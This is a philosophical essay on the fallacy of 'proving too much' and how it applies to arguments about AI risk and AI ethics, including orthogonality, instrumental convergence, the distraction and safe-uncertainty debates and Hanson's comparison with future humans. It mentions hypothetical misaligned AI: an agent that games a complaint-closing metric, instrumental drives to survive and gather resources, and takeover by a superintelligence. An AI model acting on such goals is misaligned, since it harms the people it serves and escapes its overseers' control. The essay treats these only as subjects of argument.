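# Do arguments about AI risk and AI ethics prove too much?

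## What it means for an argument to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the reasoning for its intended conclusion would also support one that we have good reason to reject. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* collects nineteenth-century textbook accounts of this objection, including the maxim "he that proves too much, proves nothing".

The overgeneralization test is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many arguments for fearing AI, or for keeping it out of some job, start from a feature that AI systems share with things people already accept. For example, nobody can fully explain how some AI systems reach their outputs, and the same is true of how some medicines work. To apply the test, we run the argument, unchanged, on an accepted technology, person or institution that shares the feature, called the comparison case, and see whether we would have to condemn that too.

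### A perfect island, and Bigfoot

The most famous example is from the eleventh century and has nothing to do with machines. Anselm, later Archbishop of Canterbury, tried to derive God's existence from the mere idea of God. Philosophers call this an ontological argument. Slightly shortened from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm*, it runs:

1. God is, by definition, a being so great that nobody can imagine a greater one.
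2. God exists at least as an idea in the mind.
3. A being that exists in the mind and in reality is greater than one that exists in the mind alone.
4. So if God existed in the mind alone, we could imagine something greater than God.
5. But we cannot imagine anything greater than God.
6. So God exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered on behalf of the "fool" who doubts all this, and Gaunilo and Anselm's *In Behalf of the Fool* preserves both the objection and the reply. Gaunilo imagines a lost island more excellent than every other land. Anyone who hears the description understands it, so the island exists in the hearer's mind. Existing in reality as well is more excellent than existing only in the mind. If the island did not exist, any real land would surpass it, so the most excellent island must exist. Gaunilo said he would not know who was the greater fool, the man who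 offered this proof or himself if he accepted it.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) gives a modern example. Someone says that you cannot be an atheist, because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. Alexander answers that it is also impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, the giant ape of North American legend, so by this reasoning nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot. He loves the move because it can dispose of an argument in seconds, even when its premises would take hours to untangle.

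As one of the post's commenters pointed out, this quick method shows you that an argument has a flaw, but not where the flaw is. Anselm's argument is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* cites Bertrand Russell's remark that it is much easier to feel sure such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Philosophers have been proposing competing accounts of the flaw in Anselm's argument for most of a thousand years.

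### The form of the test

Without the islands, the reasoning is this:

1. Argument A moves from a feature F to a verdict V: this thing has F, so it deserves V.
2. Case C also has F.
3. C does not deserve V.
4. So A, as stated, is either unsound or incomplete.

In the Bigfoot reply, F is "nobody can disprove its existence", V is "you may not disbelieve in it", and C is Bigfoot. An argument is unsound if it has a false premise or if its conclusion does not follow, and incomplete if it needs an unstated premise.

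Juthe (2008) argues in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that the test's force depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, how clearly the new argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. One of Juthe's examples is the argument that there are probably no moral principles, since even rational people disagree about what they are. By parallel reasoning, mountains probably have no heights, since people disagree about their exact heights too. The premise is plausible and the conclusion is plainly false, so a defender of the original argument has to attack the parallel. The defender might say, for instance, that people who disagree about a mountain's height at least agree on how to measure it.

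Mizrahi distinguishes several things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. If the argument is valid, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, the absurd result shows that a premise is false. If the premises are true, the absurd result shows that the argument is invalid. If the argument was meant only to give a good reason for its conclusion, not to guarantee it, the parallel case shows that the reason is not conclusive.

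When discussing valid arguments, though, Mizrahi infers a little too quickly that Anselm's argument has a false premise because the island argument has one. This follows only if the two arguments share that premise. If the false premise is specific to islands, the objection doesn't affect Anselm's argument. Much of the later debate is about whether the problem is specific to islands.

### Counterexamples, reductio and loose analogies

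A counterexample is a case that falsifies a general claim, as one black swan falsifies "all swans are white". It only works against a general claim, and people often argue without stating one. Someone who says that nobody can disprove God has not said "you may not disbelieve in anything that nobody can disprove", and might well deny believing it. The Bigfoot reply reveals that claim by relying on it. Once somebody has written the claim down, Bigfoot is an ordinary counterexample to it, so parallel arguments and counterexamples are closely related. Juthe warns that they are easy to confuse, and distinguishes them by the reasoning they use. A counterexample works by deduction, while a parallel argument works by an analogy between two whole arguments.

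*Reductio ad absurdum*, "reduction to absurdity", refutes something by showing that accepting it leads to an untenable result. In the strict form, that result is a contradiction, which refutes the supposition itself. Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, gives the example of division by zero. Suppose that x is not 0 and that x ÷ 0 equals some number Q. Then x = 0 × Q = 0, which contradicts the assumption that x is not 0, so there is no such number. Gaunilo was attacking a way of reasoning, not the existence of God. He believed in God, and Anselm's reply addresses him as a fellow Catholic.

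Rescher allows a wider sense of "reductio", in which the result need only be false or implausible and the target may be a rule or a mode of argument. A charge of proving too much is a reductio in this sense. Rescher's best example is a court case about a will. A man leaves his sister any three of the valuables in his estate and his daughter the rest. The estate consists of a town house, $30,000 in the bank, a share in the family business and some costume jewellery. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace. Rescher expects that a judge would refuse her, because the same reading of the will would have let her take the house, the money and the business share and leave the daughter only the costume jewellery.

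Testing whether an argument proves too much differs from drawing a loose analogy, which lists resemblances between two things to suggest that they share another. The test needs only the resemblance on which the argument rests, and the two cases may differ in every other respect. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, describes the method as keeping the core of an argument while varying the rest, and discusses an example. The writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. The differences between water and marijuana do not matter, because Podhoretz's premise used no other fact about marijuana. To repair the argument, Podhoretz would have had to find out how many people who never became addicts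 had also smoked marijuana.

Govier reads Podhoretz as reasoning from a correlation to a probable cause, and thinks the water example still damages his argument. But some counterexamples do little damage to a probable argument. Commenters on Alexander's post imagined a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her reply is good if the father meant that all criminals are bad influences, but it does little to weaken the claim that criminals are bad influences more often than other people are.

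### Three ways to answer

Someone whose argument fails the test can give up a premise, add a premise that excludes the comparison case, or accept that the conclusion also applies to the comparison case.

Immanuel Kant's objection to the ontological argument would require giving up a premise. Kant denied that existence is a property that can be added to a thing's other properties, and so denied that existing makes a thing greater. If he is right, step 3 must be rejected, and the arguments for God and for the island both fail because both depend on it.

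Anselm preferred to exclude the island. He answered that the reasoning applies only to a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he promised to find the lost island for anyone who could adapt the reasoning to something else. This reply does not explain what is special about God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason. The qualities that make an island great have no upper limit, since one can always imagine an island with more fruit. Knowledge does have a limit, because nobody could know more than every truth. "The greatest possible island" is therefore an incoherent idea, while "the greatest possible being" may not be. An added premise that the argument covers only things whose great-making qualities have a maximum would exclude the island. The repaired argument still has to answer Kant's objection, and an added premise needs support beyond the fact that it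 rescues the argument.

Sometimes the honest response is to accept the unwelcome conclusion, even if doing so sounds desperate. One commenter on Alexander's post thought it absurd that a certain argument about sexual coercion would also count against private property, since a very rich man can leave a destitute woman with no real choice. A Marxist replied that communists had been saying so for a couple of centuries. The commenter conceded that the charge of proving too much works only against people who reject the further conclusion. What counts as "too much" therefore depends partly on the audience, and on how good a reason there is to accept the conclusion in the comparison case.

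### A bad argument for a true conclusion

Nothing so far settles whether the original conclusion is true. Consider an example that goes back at least to a rhetoric textbook of 1850 by the American educator Henry Coppée. Slavery is wrong, someone argues, because it allows masters to beat their slaves to death. By that reasoning marriage is wrong too, because some husbands are violent. The argument fails as stated, and slavery is wrong all the same. A commenter on Alexander's post found a better reason close by: a slave has no way to leave, whereas a wife can leave a violent husband. (Where the law or poverty stops her, of course, the added premise fails, and the argument tells against that kind of marriage as well.)

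Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is faulty is itself a fallacy, which logicians call the argument from fallacy. As Juthe says, refutation by parallel argument refutes only the reasoning for a thesis, so whether the thesis is true depends on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that even if every ontological argument produced to date is unsuccessful, nobody has shown that no such argument could succeed. But someone who believed a conclusion only because of the failed argument has lost their reason for believing it, and should believe whatever the remaining evidence supports.

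### Some vocabulary for AI

Most current AI systems are models. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and gives a probability for each fragment that might come next.

Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by some measure, and a computer lowers it by gradient descent. For every parameter the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times. In symbols, each step replaces θ with

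$$\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L (the gradient) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. This process is training. The developers pick the examples and the loss, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model works, and those rules can surprise them.

An agent is a system that chooses actions, usually over many steps, to bring something about. People are agents, and so is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser until it has finished a task. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. If you love music for its own sake and take a job to pay for a piano, music is your final goal and the wage is an instrumental one. A machine's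 goals, in this sense, are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it has feelings.

A misaligned system has goals that humans don't want or didn't intend. For example, suppose a company wants satisfied customers but trains an agent to maximize the number of complaints it closes. The agent may learn to close complaints without solving anyone's problem.

### Four arguments about AI

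The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Some people conclude that a very intelligent AI is likely to have a goal disastrous for humanity. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals, and some people worry that a capable AI would pursue them in ways that harm us. Yet both theses also apply to humans. Clever people can have terrible aims, and nearly everyone wants to stay alive and have money.

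The other two arguments are about ethics. A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody fairly can. There seems to be such a gap when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person and neither its makers nor its commander could have foreseen or prevented it, so critics conclude that nobody should use such weapons. A system is opaque when nobody has a usable account of why it gives its outputs, and critics therefore object to relying on opaque systems for important decisions. But both arguments may also count against accepted practices, since commanders cannot foresee everything their soldiers will do, and doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows.

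## What makes a comparison fair and an added premise sound

A critic can find a parallel to almost any argument, and the defender can almost always point to some difference between the two cases. They can settle a dispute with the overgeneralization test only if they agree on which parallels and differences count.

### Fair comparisons

A comparison is fair if it meets three conditions:

1. The comparison case satisfies every premise of the argument.
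2. There is good evidence that the case is acceptable.
3. The verdict we refuse to pass on the comparison case is the same, in kind and degree, as the argument's verdict on its target.

The purpose of a comparison determines what counts as satisfying the premises. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, hold that two arguments are both good or both bad when they share the structure that makes them so. Their main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion after rape. In her example, you wake up and find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you unplug yourself. Thomson expects you to agree that you may unplug yourself. Woods and Hudak list what seems to make this permissible: nobody asked you, you can hardly move, you have no privacy, you cannot earn a living, and you do not know when it will end. Pregnancy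 generally lacks most of these features, so they conclude that the analogy fails.

Their objection is reasonable if the violinist case is supposed to prove that abortion is permissible, since pregnancy would then have to share whatever makes unplugging permissible. But Thomson also uses the case to attack the argument that abortion is impermissible because a fetus is a person, every person has a right to life, and this right outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens to their own body. The violinist is a person too, so by this reasoning you would have to stay connected, perhaps for life. The differences between pregnancy and kidney-sharing do not matter here, because the argument does not rely on any of them.

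Someone comparing two arguments can easily change the verdict without noticing. Govier quotes the British doctor Penelope Leach, who was answering people who defend group care for toddlers because the children adapt and develop normally. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death will also adapt, but that this doesn't prove such responsibilities are good for her or the best conditions for an adolescent. But as Govier states the argument, its conclusion was only that group care is acceptable, and something can be acceptable without being ideal. Leach needs to say that running a household at thirteen is unacceptable, which most people would probably grant.

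A good reason can also be outweighed by a stronger one. Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, criticizes Woods and Hudak for not allowing for this. In one of Alhambra's examples, NATO's secretary general had said Europe should not use the economic crisis as an excuse to cut defence spending, and Miguel Pasquau repeated the argument in a newspaper piece with education in place of defence. You could accept that both arguments give a good reason against cuts and still think Europe must cut education to control its deficit.

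If someone argues that a feature rules AI out, a critic can challenge the argument with one accepted case that has the same feature. If they argue only that the feature counts against using AI, the critic needs a case in which the feature doesn't count against the thing at all, because people may accept something despite the feature when its benefits are large.

A case also isn't good evidence if it looks safe only because people made it safe after early disasters. Suppose someone argues that AI could cause disasters, so nobody should use it without safeguards. A critic replies that fire can cause disasters too, and everyone uses fire. But modern cities can live with fire because they have fire brigades, smoke alarms and building rules, many of which followed terrible fires. For instance, after the fire of 1666 destroyed most of the old city of London, Parliament required new houses there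 to be built of brick or stone. The history of fire supports the demand for safeguards. It counts only against the more extreme argument that nobody should ever use anything that could cause a disaster.

The comparison also gives some reason to hope that people will learn to control AI as they learned to control fire, unless the first disaster is too big to learn from. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it might be. They think humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly if superintelligent AI (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field) does threaten our existence. Adding this premise could distinguish AI from fire, but the premise would need evidence.

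### Four demands on an added premise

As Woods and Hudak point out, anyone can rescue any invalid argument by adding a premise. The cheapest one is "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". An added premise is worth something only if it is

- true of AI,
- false of the comparison case,
- relevant to the harm, and
- supported by something other than the wish to save the argument.

Suppose someone argues that criminals can use AI to hurt people, so governments should control who may use it. Criminals can also hurt people with kitchen knives, which almost any adult may buy. The argument's defender adds that AI, unlike a knife, could help one person kill thousands.

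Some evidence that this is true of AI comes from an experiment by Urbina and colleagues, cited by Swoboda and colleagues. They took an AI system built to design medicines and showed that it could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. This is evidence about systems of that kind, not about a program that recommends films, so the repaired argument would support controls on some AI systems but not on AI in general. Designing a poison is also only one step towards using it, and the added premise is weaker if the other steps are the hard ones.

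The premise is false of knives, but the critic may try fertilizer instead, which can help one person kill a great many people because it can be an ingredient in bombs. The defender can accept that the argument also supports restricting fertilizer, since many governments already restrict who may buy the most dangerous kinds.

The number of possible victims is clearly relevant to whether governments should control something. AI also runs on computer chips and knives don't, but that difference gives nobody a reason to be afraid. Woods and Hudak give a more everyday example. A father who gives one young son pocket money should give the other some too, if other things are equal. He might be justified in making an exception because the second boy has been naughty, but not because of the colour of his hair.

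Finally, the experiment on chemical weapons is better support than the claim that AI is a uniquely dangerous technology, because you could believe the experiment's result without having any opinion on who should be allowed to use AI. The claim would also distinguish AI from knives, but nobody who doubted the original argument would accept it.

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, argues against treating an argument by analogy as a deductive argument with a missing premise. We can often see that two cases are alike before we can state a rule that covers both. But anyone who says two cases differ should be able to name the difference so that others can check it.

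### An example with numbers

People who argue that a technology is dangerous rarely claim to have a proof. Usually they want to show that danger is likely, or likelier than we thought. For that purpose an argument needs discriminating power: it must condemn dangerous things more often than harmless ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{condemned} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{condemned} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

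The fraction is the share of dangerous things that the argument implies are dangerous, divided by the share of harmless things that it implies are dangerous. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that something is dangerous, given that the argument implies it is, are the earlier odds multiplied by this fraction.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so before hearing any argument you give each a 5% chance of being dangerous, which is your prior. An argument then implies that 90% of the dangerous technologies are dangerous, but also that 90% of the harmless ones are. Its defender adds a premise that changes these rates to 80% and 10%.

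| | Dangerous ones condemned (of 50) | Harmless ones condemned (of 950) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a condemned technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument | 45 | 855 | 1 | 45/900 = 5% |
| With the added premise | 40 | 95 | 8 | 40/135 ≈ 30% |

The original argument sounds alarming and applies to nearly every dangerous technology, but it should not change your mind at all. Adding the premise raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. Most of the technologies the revised argument applies to are still harmless, but a 30% chance of something terrible may be reason enough to act.

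Even the good argument in this example counts against 95 harmless technologies. A hostile critic could name a dozen of them and claim that the argument proves too much. One counterexample would refute a proof, but when an argument only raises a probability, a counterexample shows only that the share of harmless things the argument counts against is above zero.

More counterexamples do more damage to an argument. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, notes that further analogies seem to add to an argument's force. If an argument condemns nine out of ten harmless things chosen at random, its ratio cannot be much above 1. But nine counterexamples that a critic went looking for provide very little evidence. Podhoretz's argument about marijuana had the opposite fault, because it gave only the numerator. The parallel about water did the same, and its ratio is 1 because people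 who never take heroin drink water too.

Nobody has a list of 1,000 technologies comparable to advanced AI, so in practice these rates are guesses. The calculation is still useful, because to do it you have to consider how often the same argument would have led people to call something harmless dangerous.

### One man's modus ponens

Philosophers have a saying that one man's *modus ponens* is another man's *modus tollens*. *Modus ponens* infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A", while *modus tollens* infers "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Gwern Branwen's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects examples. If it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer, then it is wrong to eat pigs. One person concludes that we should stop eating pork, and another that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs.

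Someone whose argument about AI would also count against large corporations can decide to worry about corporations as well, just as the Marxist accepted the conclusion about private property.

Even mathematicians have to choose between rejecting an assumption and accepting its strange consequences. The essay quotes two examples from Timothy Gowers. If the square of some fraction p/q equals 2, then some whole number is both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. If the square of some number equals −1, then that number is neither positive nor negative nor zero. Mathematicians accepted this consequence and called the number *i*. The cases differ because being both even and odd contradicts what "even" and "odd" mean, whereas "every number is positive, negative or zero" was a generalization about familiar numbers, which mathematicians could give up and still do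 useful mathematics.

With arguments about AI, the choice depends on how confident we are in each claim. If an argument's premises imply that some medicine is unacceptable, the premises taken together cannot be more probable than that conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure that the medicine is acceptable can therefore give the premises, taken together, at most a 1% chance of being true. Someone who starts out convinced both of the premises and that the medicine is acceptable has to revise at least one of these opinions, and can do so by doubting the premises or by becoming less sure about the medicine.

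G. E. Moore rejected sceptics' arguments that we cannot know there is an external world, because he was surer that he had a hand than he was of any premise in those arguments. The essay warns that the same move can license fanaticism, since a person who is certain enough of anything can use it to reject all contrary evidence. So confidence in the comparison case needs a basis. We have good reason to be sure about a medicine that has helped millions of patients in careful trials and ordinary use, and less reason to be sure about a practice we have merely never questioned.

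### The distraction argument

Dismissals of AI risk can also prove too much. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular one from newspaper interviews, blog posts and a *Nature* editorial. It concerns existential risk from AI, by which they mean the risk of human extinction:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer the debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
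2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

This conclusion is about the discussion, not about the risk. Inferring from it that the risk is not worth taking seriously proves too much. The same reasoning would imply that global warming is unimportant, since climate summits, as Swoboda and colleagues mention, put it ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. Talk of extinction would take up attention whether or not AI was likely to kill us, so the distraction is almost no evidence either way about the danger.

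The critics' best reply is to drop the inference about the risk and keep the complaint about attention. They can say that AI companies gain from moving the conversation away from harms they are causing now, and that this is not true of the people who organize climate summits. That difference is relevant if the companies really are trying to move the conversation and are succeeding.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt it. They point out that tobacco and energy companies have typically played risks down. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose.

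This is useful evidence against a large distraction, but it does not exclude a smaller one. Attention to present harms could have grown and still have grown less than it would have otherwise. The authors themselves concede that some distraction is possible, for instance if a regulator had to choose between removing bias from training data and preparing for a catastrophe. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.)

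Swoboda and colleagues examine another dismissal that is easier to refute. On this view, AI can endanger humanity only through human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and poor foresight, and since we already have reason to reduce those, we need not spend much on studying how a superintelligent AI might take over. But every nuclear reactor accident also involves some human weakness, if designers' mistakes count, and engineers still study meltdowns because they need to know which mistakes matter. A defender of the dismissal could count fewer things as human weakness, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that it is then no longer clear that every AI catastrophe would depend on one.

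### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that most Americans alive today have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to change that. He says nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future we might imagine, and wants us to "take the plunge".

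Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reads this as an inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He compares it to astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but we would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander then looks for a stronger version of the argument and tries three:

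- **Things that might kill all of humanity almost never do.** This depends on what we count. Of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But our ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account the new species wiped out the old one every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.
- **Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%.** The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might all be dead. We can make the list as long as we like, and nothing guarantees that its items are equally likely.
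- **Without proof of danger, we should assume there is none.** Early in the Covid pandemic, Alexander says, doctors treated a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason not to worry about it. The virus was spreading between people all the same.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty also fails the test. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. The rule would then give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". These probabilities add up to 150%, even though at most one of the statements can be true. The rule's results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and Alexander rightly objected to the same problem in the list of a hundred outcomes. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction therefore needs a basis other than uncertainty.

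Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander attributes to him. He says that destroying is easier than creating, so disasters are easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together, and people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate about an unfamiliar future. If that is true, people who speculate at length will condemn harmless technologies about as often as dangerous ones, and their pessimism will have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Cowen is in effect accusing the worriers of proving too much. To support the charge, he would need to show that careful people reasoning similarly expected extinction from technologies that turned out to be harmless. The charge would also have little force against worries based on experiments on actual AI systems.

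Cowen can also defend his policy without predicting a good outcome. According to the interview description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The starship is a poor test of this view, because nobody has to give up a useful technology to prepare for aliens. A new medicine is a better test. Regulators make the manufacturer show that a drug is safe enough to sell, rather than waiting for critics to prove it dangerous, even though this delays good drugs as well as bad ones. So the burden of proof does not always fall on the people who worry. To put it on them here, Cowen would have to show that AI is more like the printing press than like a new drug, and our uncertainty about AI doesn't show that.

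## Orthogonality: why a possible bad goal is not yet a likely one

Many people used to think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what was right and do it, without anyone having to make it good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, once thought so too, according to a comment on the forum post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". According to this orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent AI could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many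 paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Three claims

People who discuss the thesis often run together three claims:

- Possibility: an AI of any intelligence could have bad final goals.
- Independence: making an AI more intelligent does not push its final goals towards good ones.
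- Likelihood: the AI systems that people actually build will probably have bad final goals.

Bostrom says in a note that his orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligent AI any particular goal.

A bad goal can be possible without being likely. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, had murdered 215 of his patients, so medical skill is compatible with a wish to kill. You would still be wrong to infer that your own doctor is probably a murderer. Skill and murderous aims are compatible whether or not your doctor is a murderer, so pointing this out has a likelihood ratio of 1. It should change your mind only if you had thought that a skilled doctor could not be a murderer.

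The fact that two traits can occur in any combination doesn't show that they are independent. A person of almost any height can be fat or thin, yet tall people usually weigh more. Even when two traits are independent, that doesn't show how likely either one is. Eye colour presumably has nothing to do with honesty, but you can't infer from that how many people are honest.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of defending the possibility claim and then using the bolder ones. It points to a paper on emergency food supplies that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", which is more than he argued. The post's author also ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In the other, worded differently, 10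 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The polls are too small to show how common the mistake is, and a comment may have influenced the second. But the name makes the mistake easy, because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to many people who know some statistics.

Bostrom gives one reason why a bad goal might be likely. He says it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This would be plausible if programmers had to write an AI's goal in code, since a few lines would do for pi and nobody knows how to write down human welfare. But developers train modern models, and the goal that is easiest to write down need not be the easiest to train. People also don't always build what is easiest, as when those who need somewhere to live build houses even though sheds are easier.

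The possibility claim is still useful, even though it does not show how often attempts to build a nice AI will fail. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI safety, concludes from it that people can build a nice AI, but that if they try and fail, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead.

### Gifted children and future generations

Someone who slides from possibility to likelihood is in effect arguing like this:

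1. Very intelligent beings can have more or less any final goals.
2. Future AI systems will be very intelligent.
3. So future AI systems will probably have disastrous final goals.

The same argument would apply to a class of gifted children. They may grow up to want to cure malaria, win at chess or rule by terror, since intelligence is compatible with all of these goals. By the same reasoning, they will probably have disastrous goals and their teachers should stop helping them become cleverer, which nobody believes.

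A defender can answer that a gifted person cannot overpower everyone else, but a superintelligent AI might. This difference affects how much harm a bad goal would do, and it may justify precautions against even a small risk, but it doesn't make the bad goal more likely.

A defender of the argument would do better to deny that gifted children can grow up to have just any goals. Bostrom thinks human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical. If he is right, something keeps human goals close together, and the defender has to say what it is and why an AI would lack it.

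The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, doubts that human goals will stay close to ours for long. He makes three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, roughly in step with technology and the economy.
- In the next century or so, technological and economic change will become more than 50 times faster.

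It follows that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, even without AI. Some of them may live alongside us and be more powerful than we are. If different values and greater power are reasons to fear AI, they are also reasons to fear our grandchildren. (The argument depends heavily on the fifty-fold acceleration, which is hard to imagine without advanced AI.)

Hanson says most people who responded to him worried far more about AI than about future humans. He says they assumed future humans would share more of our values, but could hardly explain why. He lists some differences himself: people would make the AI from "metal and math" rather than by sex and parenting, its rise would supposedly be much faster, and a single dominant AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. A commenter pointed out that he had given little prominence to another difference,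 that everybody dies in the AI scenario. Hanson hopes future humans would let the older generation retire and live off their investments, but he doesn't think this is assured.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because people will design them to fill human roles, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has replied that this view needs more argument, since an AI might do a human job without sharing human values, and laws against killing people may stop working once AIs have most of the hard power.

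Carlsmith is more willing to grant what Hanson says about our descendants, although he suspects that the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be less horrified by us than Hanson supposes. Carlsmith says that if human values will drift until the world our descendants make is worthless from our point of view, anyone who cares about the future has reason to take more care over what future people value. Hanson expects us to be calmer about AI, while Carlsmith replies that we should worry more about our descendants, which is again the choice between *modus ponens* and *modus tollens*.

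We are glad that the Greeks did not make us more Greek, but Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had given them kinder values. He suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad on reflection. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot take much comfort from this, because he denies that people's values change mainly through reasoning. Carlsmith admits he still feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future people.

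Hanson's comparison is a good reply to people who fear AI merely because its values would differ from ours. Our values differ greatly from those of the ancient Greeks, and most of us think that is fine. But people who worry about a paperclip maximizer fear an AI whose goals leave no room for humans. A closer parallel would be descendants with such goals, and hardly anyone would find them acceptable.

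### Would a more intelligent AI choose better goals?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this Future-Tuesday Indifference was irrational. Bostrom, who quotes the example, takes no side, because the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, including scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

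The man illustrates how intelligence could go with a bizarre goal, because he is not making a factual mistake that more intelligence would correct. He also illustrates the gap between possibility and likelihood, since nobody expects to meet someone like him.

Arbital also appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital concedes that this argument would work equally well for any property, and so it proves too much. If a property is impossible, no number of candidates will include one that has it, just as no triangle on a flat sheet of paper has two right angles, however many you draw.

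Arbital has a better argument for a stronger thesis, that an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or defective than its goal requires. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We could plan how to make a lot of them without any special difficulty, and we would still eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans. This shows that you can use a skill without caring about what you normally use it for. But we learned to plan while wanting food, friends and many other things, so a mind that had only ever wanted paperclips might not have learned to plan so well.

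Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for existential risk equivocates. They set it out as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
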